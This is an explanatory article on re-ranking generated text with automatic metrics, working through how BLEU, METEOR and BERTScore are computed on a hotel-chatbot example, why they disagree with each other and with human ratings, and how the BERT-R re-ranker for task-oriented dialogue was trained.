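# Training a re-ranker on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, and the risks of optimising generated text for automatic metrics

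## Candidate outputs, reference texts and what a re-ranker does

A text generator produces text from an input. It might translate a sentence, summarise a news article or reply to a conversation. Most generators today are language models, neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next word. One input can lead to many different outputs, so a system that shows only one has to choose among them. In re-ranking, the generator produces several outputs for the same input (the candidate pool), a second model (the re-ranker) scores each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

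The re-ranker's scores are often based on automatic metrics, which developers use to grade generated text by comparing it with text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU and METEOR count the words and short phrases the two texts share, and BERTScore compares their word vectors from a pre-trained language model. Some re-rankers learn to predict these metric scores, and the system then returns the candidate with the highest predicted score, which may not be the one a reader would choose.

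Re-ranking is widespread in machine translation. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, the field's annual competition, used it while translating or to build their training data.

### How one input yields several candidates

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are too many possible outputs to list them all and pick the most probable. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. So practical systems use shortcuts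 called decoding methods.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It produces one output and can miss more probable ones. Suppose "The" has probability 0.6 as the first word but its most probable continuation has only 0.3, while "A" has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "The" and produces an output with probability 0.18, although starting with "A" could have given 0.36.

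Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. With a beam width of five, the program extends each of five partial outputs by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the five extensions with the highest total probability, and repeats until it has five complete outputs. It usually returns the top-ranked output and discards the other four, but a re-ranker can use them all as candidates. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) notes that these candidates tend to resemble each other. Diverse beam search, a variant, splits the beam into groups and favours differences between them.

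Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so running it again can give a different output. Plain sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token that makes the rest of the text incoherent, so most systems restrict the draw. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. Sampling can produce a large pool of candidates. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled up to 512 translations of each sentence.

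The best decoding method depends on the task. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, beam search suits translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, better than dialogue and stories. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. A pool of chatbot replies today will therefore usually come from sampling.

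### Why the most probable candidate is often a bad one

The generator already assigns a probability to each candidate, but a second model can help because the most probable candidate is often not the best. Stahlberg and Byrne showed this with a slow search procedure that is guaranteed to find the most probable output. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, and for 51.8% of them the model's most probable translation was empty. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher being better, was 30.3 for ordinary beam search and 2.1 for the exact search. Beam search produced usable translations because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty output is the most probable translation of a sentence and the best of the top ten translations is ranked tenth.

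Length explains a good part of this. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which favours short outputs. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (Vassertail and Levy, 2022) describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne tried a correction of this kind on a subset of sentences, and exact search recovered to 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search. When they instead forced the output to the length of the human translation, exact search reached 37.9. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that, for one translation model and one story model, the most probable output *of a given length* was almost always good. Probability therefore carries information about quality, and much of the trouble comes from comparing outputs of different lengths.

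A language model spreads its probability over a very large number of outputs, and the most probable one can be untypical of the rest. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which hardly anyone would ever see. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) measured the spread in translation models by drawing 1,000 samples per sentence. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%. When so many outputs share the probability, the most probable one may lead by very little, and a small error in the model's estimates can determine which output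 that is.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared probability with correctness on benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. Across different questions, the more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. Among 32 answers to the *same* question, the correlation centred on zero, with one set of mathematics problems as the exception. A re-ranker only ever compares candidates for the same input, which is the harder case. (These were tasks with right and wrong answers, so the result carries over to translation or conversation only by analogy.)

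### Choosing without a reference

A reference is a human-written output for a given input, such as a professional translation of a test sentence. A reference-based metric scores how well a candidate matches a reference. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) notes that the set of correct translations is large and usually unknown, so a candidate can differ a lot from the reference and still be right.

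Training and test collections include references that people wrote or gathered in advance. A user who types in a new sentence supplies none. Developers can therefore compute BLEU on a test set, but the running system cannot compute it for the candidates for a new sentence. There are three ways around this problem.

Developers can train a re-ranker to estimate the score a metric would give, so that it needs no reference once trained. To do this for BLEU, Vassertail and Levy had a translation model translate its own training sentences many times and scored each translation against the reference in the training set. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the score from only the source sentence and the translation. The regression target, which is the number the model learns to predict, was the BLEU score divided by 100, so a BLEU of 47.3 became 0.473.

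**Quality estimation (QE).** A QE model also scores an output from the input alone, but it usually learns from human ratings of translations rather than metric scores. COMET-QE and TransQuest, two of the models in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, predict the overall rating a person would give. QE and metric prediction can overlap. The same paper also combined four QE scores and the generator's probability in a weighted sum, using references only to choose the weights that maximised the selected translations' score on a reference-based metric.

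**Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.** This method keeps the reference-based metric as it is and lets other outputs of the generator stand in for the missing reference. Each candidate's score is its average similarity to those outputs:

score(h) = [u(h, s₁) + u(h, s₂) + … + u(h, s_M)] / M

Here h is a candidate, s₁ to s_M are M outputs that the generator sampled for the same input, and u is the utility metric, which measures how similar two texts are. The system returns the h with the highest score. The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. The option with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected utility.

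Given three candidate translations of one sentence, u is the number of distinct words that two of them share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: the train was late this morning | 0.57 (B), 0.11 (C) | 0.34 |
| B: the train was late today | 0.57 (A), 0.29 (C) | 0.43 |
| C: a train came today | 0.11 (A), 0.29 (B) | 0.20 |

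MBR returns B, the candidate most similar to the others. In practice the pool and the stand-in references are often the same set, so MBR also scores each candidate against itself. Here, those extra scores would add the same amount to every total and leave the order unchanged.

The averaging protects against abnormal outputs. Eikema and Aziz note that an empty translation scores very low because it resembles almost nothing else in the pool. However, MBR takes far more computation than QE. With 512 candidates that also serve as references, MBR needs 512 × 512 = 262,144 comparisons, while QE needs 512 scores.

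MBR also assumes that agreement is a good sign, which is safer in translation than in conversation, where valid replies can differ in kind. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent who must answer a complaint about a router with either repair steps or a draft email to the shop. Standard MBR chose a reply that mixed the two. They also built pools that mixed different kinds of reply. MBR's choice from these pools matched its choice among replies of a single kind only 36% of the time with BERTScore as the utility metric, and 48% of the time with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

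### The oracle: how much better the pool could do

Before building a re-ranker, it helps to know whether the pool contains good candidates. Researchers can check this by computing the oracle, which is the result of always picking the candidate that scores best against the reference. No re-ranker choosing from the same pool can beat the oracle on that metric. Computing the oracle requires the references.

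Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, computed it for CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with reference summaries, using the summarisation model PEGASUS. Their main metric was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words.

| Candidates | Pool size | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top beam search output | 1 | 44.23 | 87.39 |
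| Best from beam search | 15 | 51.06 | 88.50 |
| Best from top-k sampling | 15 | 52.31 | 88.64 |
| Best from top-p sampling | 15 | 53.52 | 88.87 |
| Best from diverse beam search | 15 | 54.30 | 88.97 |
| Best from all four methods | 60 | 57.70 | 89.58 |

On average, the best summary in beam search's list of 15 candidates scored almost 7 ROUGE-1 points higher than the one ranked first. Variety matters as well as number, since the best of 15 candidates from diverse beam search scored more than 3 points higher than the best of 15 from plain beam search. The best summary in the full pool of 60 scored over 13 points higher than plain beam search's first choice, a gap that Ravaut and colleagues describe as larger than the field's progress in the preceding five years.

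That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of re-ranking. Adding candidates to a pool can never lower its best score, so some of the rise comes from pool size alone, and a real re-ranker has to choose without seeing the reference. In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiments, a single random sample averaged 22.4 on METEOR over six test sets, and the oracle's pick from 30 samples averaged 32.0. MBR, choosing from 30 samples with no reference, averaged 28.8, about level with beam search at 28.6. The oracle's pick also depends on the metric. The summary with the best ROUGE-1 may not have the best BERTScore, and people may prefer a different summary to either.

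### Asking people

Finding out what people would pick requires human evaluation, which can take several forms. On a rating scale, people give each output a number. WMT's raters have used 0 to 100, and Freitag and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). In a preference choice, people pick the best of two or more outputs for the same input. Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots, works this way.

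In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a passage, give it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and grade its severity. In the scheme of Freitag and colleagues, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error adds 5, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better, and a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7. In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors without categorising them, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT.

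A translation's ranking can depend on who rates it and how. In WMT's 2020 Chinese–English evaluation, crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine. When Freitag and colleagues gave the same texts to professionals using MQM, it came second of ten, behind only another human translation. Professionals also disagree with each other. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English–Japanese translations. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 when they saw three side by side. In the side-by-side ratings, two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.2) and Algharb (82.6), scored slightly higher than the professional human translation (81.3). A text can therefore be better than its reference, and a metric that rewards closeness to the reference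 can give the better text a lower score.

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every candidate, so metrics replace them, both in choosing outputs and in grading the systems that choose them. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. Welleck and colleagues describe how this happens in selection. The score is only a learned approximation of what people want, so a search through many candidates may find one that scores high but that people don't want.

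## How BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore are computed and why they disagree

BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore all measure how closely a candidate matches a reference, but they count matches differently, so they can rank the same candidates in different orders. The differences are easy to calculate for the four replies below, which answer a guest who asked a hotel's chatbot whether parking and wifi are free. The reference is "yes the hotel has free parking and free wifi".

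| Candidate | Is it a good answer? |
|---|---|
| A: yes the hotel has free parking but no wifi | No, it is false about the wifi |
| B: both parking and internet are included at no charge | Yes |
| C: yes the hotel has free wifi and free parking | Yes |
| D: yes the hotel has free parking | True, but it leaves out the wifi |

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, so "free parking" is a 2-gram. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. These shares are the n-gram precisions, p₁ to p₄.

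Repetition could inflate the precisions, so BLEU clips the counts by letting an n-gram match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "free" twice, so the reply "free free free free" gets two matches out of four.

A very short candidate can also have high precision, because it may contain nothing that is missing from the reference. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. The full score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by the penalty:

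BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Candidate A shares 7 of its 9 words with the reference, 5 of its 8 2-grams, 4 of its 7 3-grams and 3 of its 6 4-grams. It is as long as the reference, so its brevity penalty (BP) is 1.

BLEU(A) = (7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.61

Candidate B shares only "parking", "and", and the 2-gram "parking and" with the reference. They have no 3-gram in common, so p₃ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. Candidate C contains the same words as the reference, but it swaps "parking" and "wifi", which breaks many of the longer sequences and lowers its score to 0.59. Every n-gram in candidate D occurs in the reference, so only the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 9/6), reduces its score, which is 0.61.

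Zeros like B's are common in single sentences, so developers often smooth the score by replacing zero counts with small positive numbers. SacreBLEU, a widely used program, counts the first missing n-gram length as half a match and the next as a quarter, which gives B a score of 0.10. Another method adds one to both the match count and the total for every n-gram length above one word, which gives B 0.17. A single sentence's BLEU score therefore depends partly on the smoothing method.

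### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses in BLEU. BLEU does not directly measure how much of the reference a candidate covers, it handles word order only through longer n-grams, and it often gives single sentences a score of zero.

METEOR begins by matching words in the candidate with words in the reference, using each word at most once. By default it matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. At each stage it makes as many matches as it can. If several sets of matches are equally large, it chooses the one with the fewest crossings between lines drawn from each word to its match.

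Precision, P, is the share of the candidate's words that have a partner, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that have one. METEOR combines them in a weighted mean:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

The formula puts most of the weight on recall, so METEOR penalises omissions much more than additions. A candidate with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.91, while one with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.53.

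METEOR penalises differences in word order. It groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Fewer chunks mean the order is closer to the reference.

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

If only exact matches count, P and R are both 7/9 for candidate A, so Fmean is 0.78. The paired words form two chunks, "yes the hotel has free parking" and "wifi", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/7)³, or about 0.01, and the score is 0.77. For candidate B, P and R are both 2/9. The two paired words form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/2)³, or about 0.06, and the score is 0.21.

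| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR (2005 form, exact matches) |
|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| B (correct, different words) | 0 | 0.21 |
| C (correct, different order) | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| D (incomplete) | 0.61 | 0.69 |

BLEU ranks the false reply first, less than 0.01 ahead of D, and METEOR ranks C first. Both put B last, although a guest would learn just as much from B as from C. Adding "internet" and "wifi" to the list as synonyms would raise B's METEOR score only slightly, to 0.28, and no list of single-word synonyms can pair "free" with "at no charge".

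Banerjee and Lavie tested the parts of the METEOR formula on seven Chinese–English translation systems, comparing each system's score with its average human rating. The correlation was 0.817 for BLEU, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Recall of single words, which ignores word order, reached 0.941, and the full METEOR score reached 0.964. Most of METEOR's gain over BLEU on these systems therefore came from measuring recall.

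Later versions of METEOR changed the calculation, so scores from different versions are not comparable. METEOR 1.5 gives different weights to content words and function words, and to different types of match (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*).

### BERTScore

BERTScore compares vectors instead of matching words. A pre-trained language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The "charge" in "at no charge" therefore gets a different vector from the "charge" in "charge the battery". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

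BERTScore greedily matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens may share the same match. Recall averages these best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision averages them over the candidate's. Most people report F1, which combines the two with equal weight.

R = sum of the best similarity for each reference token / number of reference tokens

P = sum of the best similarity for each candidate token / number of candidate tokens

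F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below applies this to a few words from the reference and candidate B. The similarity values are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Reference word | parking | internet | included | charge | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| parking | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| wifi | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| **Best in column** | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 | |

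Recall is (0.60 + 0.95 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.80. Precision is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.74, and F1 is 0.77. BERTScore gives "internet" most of the credit for matching "wifi", where BLEU would give it none. But the same averaging would also help candidate A. Seven of its nine words occur in the reference, mostly in the same context, so only "but" and "no" could lower its score by much.

BERTScore has two optional settings. The first weights each word by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so rare words count more and a word in every sentence counts for almost nothing. The second rescales the scores, because raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues set a baseline b by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs for each language and model. The rescaled score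 is (score − b) / (1 − b). With a baseline of 0.85, for example, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.33 and 0.67. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change the ranking.

### BLEURT, COMET, MetricX and BARTScore

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings, whereas BERTScore's underlying model is not. BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of MetricX built on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, and trained on ratings from earlier WMT competitions. BARTScore, which uses no human ratings, is the average log-probability that BART, a pre-trained text generator, assigns to the words of one text given the other as input.

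### Paraphrase

The most obvious reason the metrics disagree is that a good answer can use different words from the reference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the paraphrase shares only the word "cars" with the reference, while the other sentence repeats "people like".

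In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They used German sentences that each had at least two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and a metric passed if it scored the other correct translation above every wrong one. BERTScore passed 75.5% of the time and BLEU 36.2%. Since 71% of the examples had two wrong translations, random scores would have passed about 38% of the time, so BLEU did no better than chance. Some of its failures were probably ties at zero, because their BLEU script did not apply smoothing.

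BERTScore's advantage shrinks when the wrong translation resembles the reference. Hanna and Bojar showed this with faulty machine translations that each had two correct versions, an independent human translation and a post-edit (the same machine translation corrected by a person). When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore scored the post-edit higher than the faulty original at least 97% of the time for every type of error.

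They then made the post-edit the reference. The faulty original now shared most of its wording with the reference, but the correct alternative, the independent translation, did not. BERTScore's accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every error type except untranslated words, where it was 72.7%. BLEU's accuracy was below 13% for every error type.

Re-rankers often face a similar problem because candidates from one generator can share most of their wording but differ in one important detail. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be better at comparing very different systems than at comparing several candidates from the same system.

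### Negation and numbers

A single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but an n-gram metric counts it like any other word. Changing "and free wifi" at the end of the hotel's reference to "and no wifi" makes the reply false, and changing it to "and complimentary wifi" keeps it true, but both replies get a BLEU score of 0.75. METEOR with exact matches also gives both the same score, 0.88, although a synonym list that pairs "free" with "complimentary" would separate them. BLEU also gives "900", "91" and "ninety" the same score against a reference that quotes a price of 90 euros.

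BERTScore can in principle do better, because the vector for "free" should be closer to the vector for "complimentary" than to the vector for "no". This difference still affects only one of the nine words in the average. Its size also depends on the language model, and Hanna and Bojar cite earlier studies in which BERT handled negation poorly and represented numbers imprecisely.

They did not test negation or numbers separately. The closest test set contained sentences with difficult function words, the small grammatical words that include "not" and "or". BERTScore passed only 42.9% of these. In one example, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative ended in "right?", and the wrong ones ended in "or?" and "are not you?". BERTScore passed every example with an ambiguous word, where a mistranslation usually produces an obviously different content word. Some of these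 categories may have contained as few as five examples, so the percentages are rough.

### Word order

BLEU and METEOR score candidate C differently because they handle word order differently. Swapping "parking" and "wifi" makes no difference to the guest, but it breaks four of the seven 3-grams and four of the six 4-grams, which cuts BLEU to 0.59. METEOR matches every word and deducts only 4% for the change in order.

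BLEU can be too lenient when changing the word order changes the meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that it only mildly penalises a swap of cause and effect. For the reference "the flight was late because the crew was ill", the candidate "the crew was ill because the flight was late" reverses the explanation but scores 0.64, higher than the harmless swap in candidate C. Most of its n-grams lie within one clause or the other, so the swap leaves them unchanged.

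BERTScore has no term for word order, so order can affect the score only through the word vectors, which depend on context. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lets BERTScore detect changes that BLEU's four-word window misses. The evidence is mixed. In Hanna and Bojar's experiment with post-edits, BERTScore's accuracy on translations with reordering errors was 97.0% when the reference was an independent translation, but 44.4%, the lowest for any type of error, when the reference was the post-edit.

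### One reference, many good answers

A reference is only one of many good answers, so collecting several helps, though most test sets have only one. When there are several, METEOR scores the candidate against each and keeps the best score, and BLEU accepts n-grams from any of them.

Hanna and Bojar's figures show how much wording can affect BERTScore. For the translations with post-edits, the rescaled BERTScore between two *correct* English versions averaged 0.587. Another experiment used essays by non-native English writers that several annotators had corrected independently. Sentences that still contained five errors averaged 0.812 against another annotator's corrected version, and fixing all five errors raised the average only to 0.821. BERTScore thus gave much higher scores to faulty sentences in the reference's style than to correct sentences in a different style, though the comparison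 is loose because the essays and translations are different kinds of text.

The quality of the reference matters too. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared language pairs where human raters had ranked the reference above every machine translation with pairs where they had ranked it near the middle. It measured how well each metric's ranking of systems agreed with the raters' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the weaker references, agreement was 0.151 lower for BLEU and 0.148 lower for BERTScore, but only 0.043 lower for COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, which also reads the source sentence. Several language models that graded the translations without a reference agreed better with the raters on the pairs with weaker references than on the other pairs, by up to 0.20. This suggests that the two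 groups of language pairs differ in other ways, so the reference may not account for the whole drop.

Conversation is harder still to score, because two good replies may have almost nothing in common. The hotel guest might also get the reply "which dates are you staying?", and comparing its words or vectors with the reference would not show that it is reasonable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Chia-Wei Liu and colleagues tested BLEU, METEOR and other metrics on chatbot replies. The scores correlated very weakly with human ratings on Twitter conversations, and not at all on technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. BERTScore, which came later, handles paraphrase better but still compares each reply with a single reference.

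### Single sentences and whole test sets

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches and totals across all sentences before it calculates the four precisions. If candidates A and B were a test set of two replies, the pooled precisions would be 9/18, 6/16, 4/14 and 3/12, and BLEU would be 0.34. The average of their separate scores is 0.31. The pooled score does not show that one of the replies scored zero.

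Pooling and averaging also cancel out errors. A metric may overrate one translation and underrate the next but still give a fair total for the system that produced both. Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human ratings on their Chinese–English data was 0.964 for whole systems but only 0.331 for individual translations. On Arabic–English data, the correlation for individual translations was 0.347.

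Newer metrics still do not match human judgement, at least for difficult texts. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compares human ratings with four automatic metrics on eight models' translations of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. All four metrics had an extremely weak correlation with the human ratings of individual passages. BLEU also had almost no correlation with the raters' ranking of the models.

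Metrics can miss outright failures. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, some systems that were supposed to translate into Serbian in Cyrillic script used Latin script instead. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could detect disastrous translations, defined as those a human rated below 10 out of 100, using the cut-off score that suited each metric best. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of disasters found with the share of warnings that were correct. For Serbian, BLEU reached 18%, BERTScore 50%, and a second human rater 86%. BLEU's low result is understandable because it also gives low scores to many acceptable translations.

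A re-ranker compares candidates for a single input, so a metric's high correlation with human judgments of whole systems is weak evidence that it can guide the re-ranker well.

### BERTScore's narrow raw range

BLEU scores for single candidates can differ widely, from 0 to 0.61 in the hotel example. Raw BERTScores usually differ much less. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) gives an extreme case from Fongbe, a language of Benin. Three systems had average human ratings from 1.03 to 2.20 and BLEU scores from 1.87 to 7.18 out of 100, but their BERTScores all fell between 0.832 and 0.884. The paper attributes this narrow range to the language model's poor vectors for Fongbe, so the range should be wider for languages that the model represents better.

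A small difference in BERTScore can mean as much as a large difference in BLEU. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would find a statistically significant difference in the same direction. The gap was 3.0 points for BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, and 0.014 for BERTScore, on a scale of 0 to 1.

BERTScore's narrow range does not affect its own ranking of candidates, but it means that a plain average of raw BLEU and BERTScore values mostly reflects BLEU. Suppose one candidate has a BLEU of 0.30 and a BERTScore of 0.95, and another has 0.45 and 0.86. The second candidate has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.63, even though a gap of 0.09 is very large for BERTScore and a gap of 0.15 is ordinary for BLEU on single sentences.

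### How far the metrics agree with each other and with people

Despite these differences, the metrics are often correlated. For summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, Ravaut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares vectors. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and BARTScore was lower, at 0.66.

In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Pierre Colombo and colleagues compared how automatic metrics and human raters rank systems. The rankings from old and new metrics were much more similar to each other than to the human rankings. When BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore all give the same output the highest score, that is weaker evidence of quality than agreement between three independent measures would be, because all three compare the output with the same reference. An unusual but good answer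 can score badly on all of them.

Correlations with human ratings also vary a lot from one test to another. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on WMT's 2018 data. For 16 German–English systems, BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.999 with human ratings, only slightly higher than BLEU's 0.971. For five Turkish–English systems, BLEU's correlation was 0.657 and BERTScore's was 0.499, but weighting rare words more heavily raised BERTScore's to 0.826. With so few systems, one or two unusual results can change the correlation greatly.

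WMT's 2025 evaluation is broader, covering 14 language pairs with references and around 20 systems for each. The table shows some of its results. YiSi-1 compares word vectors much as BERTScore does, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. GPT-4.1, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, graded the translations from a written instruction, without a reference. The candidate-only model is a control that scores a translation without access to the source or the reference.

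| Metric | Individual texts | Whole systems | Whole systems, without those probably tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.539 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Candidate-only model | 0.494 | 0.572 | 0.684 |

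The column for individual texts is the most relevant to re-ranking because it shows how often a metric put two translations of the same text in the same order as the human rater, with allowance for ties. BLEU, BERTScore and the trained metrics are all within 0.02 of each other. They are only about 0.05 to 0.06 above the candidate-only model, so comparing a translation with the source or the reference added little to ranking accuracy.

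The metrics rank in a different order when they are used to compare whole systems instead of individual texts. GPT-4.1 agreed best with the raters on whole systems, although it did worse than BLEU on individual texts. COMET-22 agreed with the raters much less than BLEU did when Lavie and colleagues included every system, but equally well after they removed the systems whose developers had probably used metrics for tuning.

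These results surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had beaten BLEU and BERTScore in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: they had chosen unusually difficult source texts, the passages were longer and fewer, and the languages were more varied. They could not say which of these mattered, and one year's results are not enough to conclude that BLEU is as good as COMET in general.

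WMT (2026) kept BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and COMET-22 on its list of planned baselines for the following year, alongside newer language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The conference programme on Machine Translate, a website about the field, lists the resulting paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". WMT also announced that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had post-edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. Post-edited references are cheaper to produce, but they recreate the condition in which Hanna and Bojar found BERTScore weakest, when a faulty translation shares its wording with the reference and a correct one does not.

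## A re-ranker trained to predict several metrics at once

BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore are wrong in partly different ways, so a re-ranker trained to predict all three might choose better than one trained on a single metric. *Context Matters in Semantically Controlled Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Maier and colleagues, 2021) describes such a re-ranker, BERT-R, built for a chatbot that helps people with hotels, restaurants and trains. BERT-R predicts six scores for each candidate reply and picks the reply with the highest total. Its choices scored higher on every metric than the generator's own output, but human raters did not rate them higher.

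Some evidence suggests that combining metrics helps. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) reports that averaging BERTScore with a metric based on whole-sentence vectors improved agreement with human ratings of translations by 8%. Combining metrics that relied on similar information helped less. Three of BERT-R's six targets are versions of BERTScore, so the targets are less varied than six distinct metrics would be.

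### Building the training data

Liu and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a collection of over 10,000 written conversations between people about tasks such as finding a hotel or a taxi. The human assistant's replies serve as the references.

Their generator, CSC-GPT, is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It receives the user's latest message and a dialogue act, a code for what the reply has to convey. In one example, the user asks whether a hotel provides free parking, and the dialogue act lists "internet=yes; parking=yes". The human assistant wrote "Yes, free parking and free wifi!"

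For each turn, the team sampled five replies from CSC-GPT, using top-k sampling with k = 5 and top-p sampling with p = 0.9. They sampled only five to limit computation. They then removed duplicates and dropped the last turn of every conversation, which is usually a thank-you or a goodbye. Finally, they added the human reply to each turn's examples, so that the model would learn what human communication looks like, and deleted any generated reply identical to it.

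Each reply got six scores. Five of them compare it with the human reply: smoothed BLEU-4 (the standard form of BLEU), METEOR, and the precision, recall and F1 of BERTScore. The sixth is the cosine similarity between ConveRT's embeddings of the reply and the user's message. ConveRT is a small model pre-trained on Reddit conversations, and Liu and colleagues included this score to measure how well a reply fits the conversation. A human reply scores 1, or very nearly 1, on the first five because it is its own reference.

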